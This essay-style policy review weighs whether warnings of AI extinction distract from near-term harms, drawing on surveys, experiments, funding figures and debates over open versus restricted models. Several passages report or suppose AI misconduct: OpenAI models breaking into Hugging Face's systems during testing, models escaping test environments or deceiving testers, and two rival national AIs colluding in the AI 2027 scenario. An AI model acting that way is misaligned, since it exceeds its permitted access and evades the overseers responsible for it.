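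Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change. The *finite pool of worry* hypothesis holds that people can only worry so much, so worrying more about one threat makes them worry less about others. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed it in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Some early evidence supported it. After the 2008 recession, concern about climate change fell, and people expressed this as doubt that the problem was real or serious.

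Worry about one threat could instead spread to others, which *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* describes as *affect generalisation*. The pandemic made it possible to compare the two ideas because it gave nearly everyone a serious new worry at the same time.

Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They rated climate change as serious as before on three of four measures. On the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", the average rating fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Respondents also became slightly more convinced that humans were changing the climate. Three months into lockdown, 55% said climate change was a bigger threat to the world's future than Covid-19, and 33% said the reverse.

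What people talked about changed much more. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets. The share containing "climate" fell from 0.145% before the pandemic to 0.064% during its first months. Only 1.5% of tweets in those months contained "covid". If those tweets had displaced all other topics equally, the share for "climate" would have fallen only to about 0.143%. Some tweets about the pandemic used other words, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. People who like to discuss global threats may have switched from climate change to the pandemic, or there may have been less to discuss once lockdowns stopped the climate protests.

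*Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) examined every link shared on Facebook in the United States between August 2019 and December 2020. Sharing of climate content fell by 80% as Covid-19 spread in spring 2020. It recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires and droughts, so a dramatic event could still draw attention back to climate change.

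Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention in the United States, Italy and China. As attention to Covid-19 rose, attention to climate change fell, but worry about climate change did not. Worry about the two threats tended to rise together, as affect generalisation predicts. Sisco and colleagues conclude that there may be a finite pool of attention, but that there is little evidence for a finite pool of worry. However, a 2025 review, *Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, calls the evidence mixed and cites research in which worry about climate change fell during armed conflicts.

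These findings may not carry over to AI. Existential and near-term AI harms have more in common than a virus and the climate do, so worry could spread more easily from one to the other. Someone who reads that AI might kill everyone may also come to distrust the software that screens job applications. But the similarity could also increase competition for attention, because the same few reporters and parliamentary committees deal with both.

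### Experiments with headlines

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the most direct test of the distraction claim for AI. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in total. They registered their hypotheses before collecting the data, which prevents researchers from choosing a hypothesis to fit the results.

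In each experiment, one group read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the groups' texts would differ in content but not in style.

Participants then rated AI's existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Hoes and Gilardi used three measures:

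- *Capability* is how likely people think it is that AI will cause, or be capable of causing, an outcome.
- *Likelihood* is how likely they think the outcome is within ten years.
- *Impact* is how significant they think the outcome would be if it happened.

Study 1, in February, surveyed 3,000 Americans and measured only capability. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that the capability question might mix up likelihood and impact, so in Study 2, in May, they asked 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons about each separately. Study 3, in June, used all three measures with 4,800 Americans.

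The table shows how much higher or lower the average rating was among people who read the existential headlines than in the control group. The adjusted p-value in brackets shows how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, corrected for the number of hypotheses. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses, so without the correction, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5% threshold by luck even if none of the effects were real.

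| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (0.00) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential risks, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (0.00) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
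| Impact of immediate risks, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing an existential catastrophe. On most measures, they did not reduce concern about immediate risks, and in Study 1 they increased it. In Study 3, people in every group rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 points in the perceived impact of immediate risks in Study 2. The larger Study 3 found a small rise instead, and its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.2 to a rise of about 0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42 among Americans. This is a better reason to dismiss the Study 2 result than its adjusted p-value, which is just above 5% and practically the same as one just below.

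But half the people in Study 2 were British, and Study 3 had no British participants. If the headlines had no effect on the Americans in Study 2 and lowered the British ratings by 0.84 points, the average would have fallen by 0.42, and Study 3 could not have detected the effect on Britons. Nothing published suggests that Britons reacted differently, but a repeat in Britain would be worth running.

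People rated the impact of existential risks about as high as that of immediate risks and benefits, which is also strange, because human extinction would surely be far worse than an immediate harm such as biased hiring. They may not have been imagining literal extinction, or the scale, which stops at 10, may have been too short to show the difference.

Reading five headlines once is also very different from years of news coverage, and the experiments couldn't show how editors, legislators or funders respond. Nor could they test whether time spent reading about extinction leaves readers less time for other news, because the control group read nothing. The results show that frightening headlines don't displace people's existing worries, but a newspaper that replaced all its articles on deepfakes with articles on extinction could still leave its readers less informed about deepfakes.

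### The evidence from 2023

Swoboda and colleagues take much of their evidence about institutions from Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to those who worry about existential risk. In 2023 he looked for signs that the spring's warnings about existential risk had distracted from present harms. Those warnings included an open letter calling for a pause in AI development, Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and the one-sentence statement on extinction.

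Between June and November 2023, members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, election interference, privacy and workers' rights. President Biden issued an executive order on AI five months after the warnings about existential risk, and it included provisions on near-term harms. President Trump revoked the whole order in January 2025.

Grunewald also found that, after the warnings, people Googled most critics of AI's present harms, and the critics' organisations, about as often as before or more often. He then estimated how interest in existential risk affects interest in other topics. When searches about existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3 standard deviations, while searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for "AI ethics" fell by 0.1. Most of the other effects were too small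 to tell apart from zero. These estimates assume that only general interest in AI affects both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is unlikely to be true.

On Twitter, critics such as Emily Bender and Meredith Whittaker gained followers faster during and after the warnings of existential risk. Donors also kept supporting such critics. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, or about $440,000 a year, up from about $110,000 a year under its 2021 grant. In November ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

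Lastly, Grunewald considered whether warnings of climate catastrophe had distracted people from other environmental problems. While concern about the climate grew, exposure to outdoor air pollution fell in richer countries and stayed about the same in poorer ones. But exposure might have fallen faster if nobody had been talking about the climate, so this comparison is weak evidence either way.

Grunewald calls each of his five kinds of evidence weak, and thinks they are more convincing together. The evidence makes it very unlikely that attention to present harms suddenly collapsed. It doesn't rule out a slower decline, because he was writing only about half a year after the warnings, and foundations may take longer to change their priorities. ChatGPT had also made people much more interested in AI in general, which could have hidden a small distracting effect.

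Another possibility is that extinction never held enough of the public's attention to displace other concerns. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the best-known warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group, and those about jobs and children did best.

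Some people who want the public to demand action on AI's dangers, including extinction, conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. If they are right, attention to near-term harms can also help people who worry about existential risk, by creating demand for AI regulation in general.

### Harms that governments leave off the agenda

In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, Domínguez Hernández, Katell and colleagues (2024) argue that the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain and the G7 countries' Hiroshima process gave priority to speculative catastrophes and overlooked documented harms, even though the public worried about them. They call the result a "visibility gap".

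A review meant to show what was missing from the discussion covered 167 papers on the harms and risks of large AI models. It sorted the problems into 14 categories, ranging from harms to individuals, such as discrimination, to environmental damage. Many of the papers dealt with bias. Academics had evidently kept studying present harms, so any gap was between what researchers had found and what governments chose to discuss.

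The summit's programme supports their complaint. Three of the four roundtables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered threats to democracy, human rights and fairness. The British government said in advance that it did not mean to play down bias, misinformation or automation, and that other international processes and national policies could best address them. Swoboda and colleagues defend this choice by comparing it with climate summits, which concentrate on global warming and leave air pollution and habitat loss to others. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a biased model can go on sale in 100 countries on the same day, so its harms aren't local in the way a polluted river's are.

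Whether concern about existential risk took time from present harms also depends on what the summit would have been like without that concern. If Britain would have held a summit on AI anyway and given all four roundtables to present harms, the concern took three of them away. If Britain held the summit only because of fears about catastrophe, present harms got one roundtable they would not otherwise have had. The review by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues doesn't address this, because it covers research on AI's harms and not how governments choose their agendas.

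Agendas also affect whom governments consult. A minister who is worried about extinction will naturally invite people who study it, and may then ask them for advice on everything else about AI. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues point out that AI disproportionately harms marginalised communities, which rarely have much say in decisions about it. If experts on extinction replace people who know about these harms, the harms may receive less attention without anyone having decided to ignore them. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) similarly argues that accounts of AI risk can enter policy-making and narrow the range of approaches governments consider. It describes this as a potential effect, and showing how often it happens would require records of meetings and decisions.

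### What AI researchers worry about most

Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports on a University College London survey that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question: "What worries you most about AI?" If talk of extinction had taken over the field, its researchers should be among the first to show it.

Karanam and her colleagues sorted 3,718 answers by hand. Only 3.4%, or about 126 people, named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), incorrect or inappropriate use (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%).

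Karanam presents the 3% as the share of researchers who are most worried about existential risk. But the percentages in her full table add up to about 137%, so some answers must fall under more than one heading. The 3.4% therefore seems to include everyone who mentioned existential risk, even alongside other worries. However, some related worries have their own headings, such as alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). Adding these brings the total to at most 10.4%. Some people who wrote about malicious use may also have been thinking of catastrophes such as an engineered pandemic.

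The two surveys asked different questions, so the result can be consistent with the median estimate of the risk in Katja Grace's survey, 5% or 10%. A researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, because she sees it every day.

The survey also didn't cover how much governments should spend on preventing extinction, and someone who rarely thinks about extinction might still want them to spend far more. It does show that years of prominent warnings had not made extinction the main worry of most people in the field. Without an earlier survey with the same question, it can't show whether worry about present harms had fallen.

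### Autumn 2026

The claim faced a new test in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with his warning. The risk of extinction suddenly received far more attention than in 2023.

Marcus argued that the constant focus on the end of the world had made AI's existing harms worse, and that campaigners had raised perhaps close to $1 billion without producing a working solution to the problem they feared. Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, cited the science policy expert Jack Stilgoe, who says that claims about existential threats may obscure real dangers even if nobody intends it. Ball wanted urgent laws against fraud, deepfakes, AI-generated child pornography and the violation of artists' copyright. He did not doubt that Coxon and Hubinger were sincere, but he blamed journalists,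 who in his view hardly asked how Hubinger had arrived at his estimate or how the catastrophe would happen.

Americans' concern about AI's effect on their everyday lives held steady during September's surge of attention to extinction. It should have fallen if such attention reduces concern about present harms. The best evidence comes from Quinnipiac University, which asked Americans the same question in March and September. In September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, little changed from March. In the same poll, 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival.

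Other polls fit this picture, but they are harder to compare. In August, job losses were the main fear about AI, according to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*. Ten days after Coxon's resignation, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that jobs were still a major concern and that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) found that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. Gallup published that figure only a week after the resignation, so it probably reflects opinion from before the surge.

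Later polls show widespread unease about AI but don't separate existential risk from present harms. In October, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In one, by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

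All these polls measure opinion and worry, and worry can hold steady while attention falls sharply. In June 2020, during the pandemic, Britons took climate change as seriously as they had a year earlier but tweeted about it less than half as often. One would therefore expect the steady results in the Quinnipiac polls even if newspapers had almost stopped writing about present harms.

Nobody seems to have published a count of news stories from autumn 2026 that could show whether this happened. A useful count would compare the number of stories about harms such as AI fraud or biased software before and after 8 September, not just their share of all AI stories. It would also have to allow for a general rise in interest in AI. It is too early to judge from legislation, because most bills take more than three months to become law.

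The surge prompted some coverage of present harms, including Ball's article and Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn't Hypothetical. It's Already Here* (2026), which used public alarm about a future catastrophe to draw attention to AI's failures in health care and war. A few articles don't show that total coverage rose, but they show that a debate about extinction can prompt critics to write about the harms they consider more important.

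Ball also raised the problem that talk of machines escaping human control could distract people from a company's responsibility for a present harm, even when that harm is front-page news. A count of stories would miss this kind of distraction. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, many reports said that the AI had "gone rogue". The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking, and that its engineers had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. In her view, the company simply lacked proper security.

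So far, the public still seems to hold people responsible for the harm AI could do. When Quinnipiac University asked Americans which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. This is an imperfect measure of concern about near-term harms, because a person could use AI to start a pandemic. But it suggests that, even at the height of the alarm about rogue machines, more Americans worried about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own.

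## Measures that serve both concerns and measures that set them against each other

Existential risk and near-term harms compete for attention only to the extent that they need different measures. A rule requiring companies to report serious AI incidents serves both concerns, because it might reveal either a biased hiring program or a model that deceives its testers. A ban on releasing powerful models, however, might reduce one danger while increasing another.

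### How smaller harms could build up

Most accounts of an AI catastrophe describe one sudden event, such as a superintelligent machine seizing control. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this *decisive* risk and contrasts it with *accumulative* risk, in which many smaller AI harms gradually weaken society until a shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Her example is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fake content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. None of these problems would destroy civilisation by itself. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they are told start to riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars while governments are too busy with their own crises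 to cooperate.

If this could happen, some work on present harms is also work on existential risk. How much that work matters for existential risk depends on whether the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh responds to the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity by arguing that the modern world is far more connected, as Covid-19 showed. That explains how a collapse could spread, but not why the survivors could never rebuild, and most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

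Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to think accumulative risk is less plausible than decisive risk, though she doesn't estimate the probability of either. Narayanan and Kapoor compared their position with hers in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They also want more attention to gradual damage, but they think it is unlikely to be existential.

### One chain of causes

Present AI could also make other catastrophes more likely. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, use the term *risk factor* for something that may not be an existential risk itself but increases the chance of a catastrophe or makes it harder to respond to one. War between great powers is the usual example, because it might lead to the use of nuclear or biological weapons.

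One proposed causal chain starts with recommender systems, the programs that choose what people see on social media. These systems spread misinformation and polarise the public, which weakens the response to a pandemic and so makes the pandemic more likely to become an existential catastrophe. The evidence is weaker for the later steps in the chain.

Companies train recommender systems to hold people's attention, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite research finding that this favours content that makes people angry. Before the 2016 American election, a Russian organisation used features of Facebook's feed to gather large groups of like-minded users and gradually prepare them for disinformation. That is good evidence that people can exploit these systems, but it doesn't show how much the systems change what people believe. During the 2020 election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook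 and Instagram users a feed that simply showed the newest posts first. Three months later, these users were no less polarised than others, although three months might not be enough to undo the effects of many years.

As an example of misinformation weakening the response to a crisis, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen point to the conspiracy theories about Covid-19 vaccines that spread on social media. In a 2020 experiment by Sahil Loomba and colleagues, the share of British and American adults who said they would definitely get vaccinated fell by about six percentage points after they saw false claims about the vaccines. The experiment did not measure how many people got vaccinated.

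Nobody has observed the step from a weaker response to an existential catastrophe. A population that refuses vaccines will suffer more deaths, but there has been no pandemic in which public cooperation decided whether humanity survived. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their whole account a hypothesis.

Even a weak causal link to extinction can matter, because so many lives are at stake. Suppose there is a 1% chance this century of a pandemic that would kill everyone unless people responded well, and a 20% chance that they would respond badly. The risk of extinction from such a pandemic is then 0.2%. If misinformation raises the chance of a bad response from 20% to 22%, the risk rises to 0.22%, which adds 1.6 million expected deaths in a population of 8 billion. A reform of social media that removed a tenth of this effect would prevent 160,000 of those expected deaths.

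But a stockpile of protective equipment that lowered the chance of a bad response by two percentage points would save ten times as many. The chain therefore gives people who worry about extinction a reason to support work on misinformation, but not necessarily to put it first.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen trace several other chains. For example, rivalry between states could lead to an AI arms race in which developers neglect safety. On their map, this rivalry affects five of the six sources of existential risk, while AI surveillance affects only one, a repressive regime that lasts forever. They tentatively conclude that rivalry between states matters more for future research, but warn that this is very uncertain. Counting connections may even be misleading. Surveillance has the shortest path to existential catastrophe, because a permanent dictatorship would itself be one.

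### Policies meant to help whatever AI becomes

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which means acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage when it does. They divide resilience policies into four groups:

| Group | Examples | Meant to help if AI becomes superintelligent? |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting society's foundations | Supporting the free press and fair labour markets | Yes |
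| Building the means to respond | Research on risks, transparency rules, government expertise, international cooperation | Yes |
| Direct protection | Early warning systems, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers, helping defenders adopt AI | Yes |
| Spreading AI and control over it | Open models, more competition, several regulators instead of one | No, it might make such a system harder to control |

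They call the first three groups "no regret" policies because they expect them to help regardless of how AI develops. The claim is most convincing for the second and third groups. Incident reports can reveal a faulty medical program or a model that tries to escape its test environment. The first group would help less against a superintelligent machine. A free press might expose a company that hid its test results, but a fairer labour market would do little to stop a system that had already escaped.

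"No regret" policies also have an opportunity cost, since money spent on them can't go to measures that do more for one of the two concerns. Suppose a shared measure does 3 units of good whatever AI becomes, one specialised measure does 5 units only if AI becomes superintelligent, and another does 5 units only if AI stays normal. The shared measure has the highest expected value only for someone who puts the chance of superintelligence between 40% and 60%.

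### Agreeing on measures without agreeing on reasons

Shared measures can still be the best choice for two groups that are each certain the other is wrong. Suppose each group can pay for one measure, and each thinks its own specialised measure does 5 units of good, a shared measure does 3, and the other group's specialised measure does none. If both pay for their own measures, each group counts 5 units in total. If both pay for the shared measure, each counts 6. However, a group would count 8 if it paid for its own measure while the other paid for the shared one, so they may need a firm agreement to both choose the shared measure.

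In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) suggested that people focused on existential risk and people focused on near-term harms could cooperate through *incompletely theorised agreements*, an idea from constitutional law. In such an agreement, people adopt a practical measure and leave their deeper disagreement unresolved. This suits urgent problems where the underlying dispute can't be settled soon. Stix and Maas say such agreements helped make the Universal Declaration of Human Rights possible.

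One proposal lists four areas for agreement on AI: norms for publishing research that people might misuse, rules for military AI, protection against disinformation, and limits on systems that secretly shape people's behaviour. One person may support the last of these to stop companies from manipulating their customers, while another may support the same law to prevent a future regime from imposing its values forever.

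*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), published in the magazine Asterisk that November, lists 11 points on which two opposing sides in the debate about AI's future agree. One side wrote *AI 2027*, and the other, Narayanan and Kapoor, wrote an essay on AI as a normal technology. Both sides agree that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and keep current systems from controlling anything critical, such as nuclear weapons or data centres. They also want independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, more technical experts in government, and governments that watch for companies whose AI is rapidly improving itself in secret.

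Their reasons differed. Narayanan and Kapoor think that people can manage AI with other controls even if alignment remains unsolved. *AI 2027* takes the same view of weaker systems but predicts that those controls will fail once AI becomes much more capable than people.

Some shared forecasts soon looked too cautious. Both sides expected that AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. If mathematics counts as science, that forecast was wrong within a year, when AI solved the Millennium Prize problem on fluid flow. They also expected AI to speed up AI research, but not dramatically. METR now estimates that progress at Anthropic has nearly doubled in speed. The proposed measures still make sense, because faster research is another reason to watch for secret acceleration.

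People who agree on a general aim may still disagree about a real case. The joint statement said that information about AI's capabilities needed to reach the public quickly, but two people who agreed with that could differ on whether Anthropic was right, a year later, to redact so much of METR's evidence.

Stix and Maas argue that an agreement such as "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development" is too vague to require anything, but can still discourage people from discussing their differences. They call this the worst of both worlds, and recommend agreeing on something concrete, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests. They also warn that an agreement may break down without notice as AI changes, and that people who settle on one policy too early may never discover another that both sides would have preferred.

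A united group of experts may also have less influence than Stix and Maas hoped. They compare the biologists who set shared safety standards for genetic engineering in 1975 with the nanotechnology researchers who quarrelled publicly in 2003, but a few selected cases can't show that unity caused the different outcomes. By May 2026, according to Narayanan and Kapoor, the American federal government had taken no concrete action even on measures that both sides supported, such as transparency and audits. California had done more with its 2025 law on catastrophic risks, which makes the largest developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

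### Restricting powerful models or opening them up

The fourth group of policies is the first on which the two concerns conflict. If only a few companies have powerful AI, governments can watch them closely, which might help to contain a dangerous system. But those companies, and the officials who license them, then have more power over everyone else. Publishing the models spreads that power but also makes the models available to terrorists.

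Narayanan and Kapoor prefer openness. They recommend cautiously pursuing the fourth group of policies while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. This approach works for policies that a later government can reverse, such as having several regulators, but it works badly for open models because nobody can recall the copies.

In May 2026 they defended their position in another essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, had accepted that AI would affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers unusual enough to justify extraordinary measures, such as stopping companies from selling some products. Narayanan and Kapoor describe three features that make a government's intervention extraordinary:

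- It restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened.
- It restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose products criminals might misuse.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration.

The more of these features a measure has, the better the justification it needs.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument is that restrictions on AI would have to become steadily harsher. Controls on nuclear weapons have required decades of diplomacy and even military action, although enriched uranium is hard to get. They say that AI has no such physical bottleneck and that rivals can match leading models within months. A government determined to keep dangerous abilities out of reach would need to license each new model, restrict open ones and perhaps stop researchers from moving abroad. The government could demand the same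 powers again when the next powerful technology appeared.

Narayanan and Kapoor give limits on encryption as an example of a restriction that would have done great damage. The American government once limited exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the limits, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping. The internet also enabled new kinds of computer attack, and people responded by improving software and paying for reports of flaws rather than by restricting computers. Similarly, to prevent biological attacks, Narayanan and Kapoor would check orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, which helps whether or not the attacker uses AI.

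The claim about bottlenecks is too strong. Training a leading model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which very few companies can make, so governments do have something physical to control. But running a copy of an existing model takes far fewer chips, so the claim is a much stronger argument against attempts to contain a model after its release.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that short delays can help defenders. Suppose a new model can find flaws in hospital software, hospitals need nine months to fix them, and an open model with the same ability will appear in six months. If the company releases its model to everyone, attackers have nine months to use it. If only defenders get it for the first six months, attackers have three. But if the hospitals do nothing during the delay, attackers still get nine months, starting later. Restriction and resilience are therefore each more useful in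 this case when combined.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) counters that defenders' tools are no help if the tools themselves are misaligned. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on an AI to defend them against the other's, and the two AIs make a deal with each other. Making AI more widely available would not prevent this and might make a response harder, just as governments would find it harder to enforce sanctions through thousands of cryptocurrencies than through a few large banks.

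The AI Futures Project also rejects the choice between open and restricted models as a "strawman". Its members don't want to ban open models while leaving companies alone. They favour limits on the companies and treaties between countries, because they expect companies to reach dangerous abilities long before open developers do. They argue that such limits would reduce both the risk of a takeover and the concentration of power. They consider Narayanan and Kapoor about "75% allies" on most other policies.

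This is a good answer to the claim that every restriction favours large companies. But if open models are only a few months behind, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, limits on companies would not contain dangerous abilities for long unless they also applied to open developers. And a treaty that gave governments control over training would shift power from companies to governments.

In the incidents of summer 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. This is awkward for Narayanan and Kapoor, who wrote in a 2025 guide to their position in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Rules about who may use a finished product would not have prevented the break-in. Better security inside the company might have, and both sides could support rules requiring it, because such rules don't depend on whether the model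 is later open or restricted.

### When a compromise is worse than either choice

One side wants to restrict powerful models and the other wants to open them up. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a compromise will work, because measures that defend against one danger can make the other worse. A partial restriction may leave most of the danger of openness in place and still concentrate power.

Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous model, and each has a 20% chance of publishing it unless a licensing law prevents this. The first release does 100 units of harm, and later releases add none because everyone already has the model. Restricting developers also does harm by concentrating power, 100 units if the law restricts all ten and 50 if it restricts five.

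| Developers restricted | Chance of a release | Expected harm from a release | Harm from concentrated power | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 89 | 0 | 89 |
| Five | 67% | 67 | 50 | 117 |
| All ten | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The compromise is the worst option because one release is enough to cause the harm. Restricting half the developers does half the harm of restricting everyone but removes only a quarter of the danger. With these chances of release, the compromise stays the worst option as long as the harm from a release is between about 0.75 and 2.3 times the harm from restricting everyone. Outside that range, one of the extremes is worse than the compromise, which becomes second best.

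A measure that covers only some companies can still reduce many near-term harms. If ten companies sell biased hiring software, each product harms the people it screens, so a law that covers five of the companies removes about half the harm.

Compromise also works well for research funding, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, because a study of how criminals use AI doesn't undo a study of how models deceive their testers. Suppose the first $1 million spent on either subject does 6 units of good and a second $1 million on the same subject does 2. Splitting $2 million equally between the subjects then does 12 units of good, compared with 8 if it all goes to one.

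The two sides still disagree about what would count as an equal split. Narayanan and Kapoor say that AI safety research concentrates on harmful capabilities, and they want more money for questions that matter if AI is a normal technology. The AI Futures Project replies that research on problems such as bias outnumbers research on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one at the major AI conferences. It also estimates that Microsoft alone has more than 400 people working on bias, privacy and fairness, while all companies combined have about 125 working on alignment or existential risk (a rough projection from a 2022 estimate). Both sides may be right about the research they count, but their counts don't show where another $1 million would do the most good.

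Some measures that look like opposites can also both be carried out in full. Kasirzadeh recommends central oversight of the most advanced AI development, to deal with decisive risk, and a network of bodies that watch for accumulating damage in areas such as finance. Having many monitors doesn't require giving many people access to powerful models. The plan wouldn't remove the worry about concentrated power at the centre.

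A compromise over when to publish a model can succeed where a compromise over which developers to restrict fails. If every developer gives defenders a few months with a new model before publishing it, hospitals can repair their software and the public still gets the model. This delay deals with people who misuse AI, but it would not make a model that nobody could control safe to publish.

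## Rules for dividing attention between the two

Philanthropists give far more money to AI safety than to work on AI's near-term harms, while American legislators pass far more laws about near-term harms. Which concern needs more attention therefore depends on the kind of attention, such as funding or legislation, and on the rule for dividing it. One rule is to spend each dollar where it does the most good, another is to give every worldview a share, and a third is to compare the complaints each affected person could make.

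### Money, researchers and laws

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 13 funders, whose giving totalled about $566 million in 2025 and is expected to reach $1.85 billion in 2026. Some of this money is counted twice because funders also give to one another.

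Nobody seems to keep a similar list for near-term harms. Ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years, starting in autumn 2025, for work on AI's effects on democracy, education, culture, jobs and security (MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, but it leaves out what companies spend on privacy and fairness and what governments spend on enforcing ordinary consumer and anti-discrimination law.

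| | AI safety | Near-term harms |
|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | About $566 million in 2025, about $1.85 billion expected in 2026 | $100 million a year from one group of foundations |
| Full-time staff, 2025 | About 1,100 | No comparable count |
| Papers at ten conferences, 2025 | 1,282 | 1,213 |
| US state laws, 2025 | 2 on the most advanced models | 67 on deepfakes alone |

The two columns overlap. The OpenAI Foundation accounts for $250 million of the expected AI safety money in 2026, but its programme also covers AI's effects on young people. The staff figure comes from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which put the field at 400 people in 2022. Its list includes the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, both better known for work on present harms. Even with this overlap, the staff total is probably too low. One reader noticed that the author had consistently revised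 estimates for past years upward, and suggested the true number might be 50% to 100% higher.

Papers are even harder to sort into existential risk and near-term harms. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, when they overtook papers on AI ethics. But of the 2,182 safety papers, only 28 were mainly about controlling AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most were about how models work internally, how to provoke them to misbehave, or how to train them to behave better. Such research might help prevent a catastrophe, and it also makes ordinary chatbots more reliable.

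Ethics papers therefore outnumber safety papers by about two to one over the six years, and papers directly about catastrophic dangers by about 150 to one. The AI Futures Project estimates that work on bias exceeds work on catastrophic misalignment by at least ten to one, which is between those two ratios.

Researchers divide into the two fields more clearly than topics do. Roytburg (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found that more than 80% of collaborations stay within one field. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that 75% of ethics papers never refer to safety research. A funder can move money between the fields in a day, but a researcher who moves will need new colleagues and a lot of new reading.

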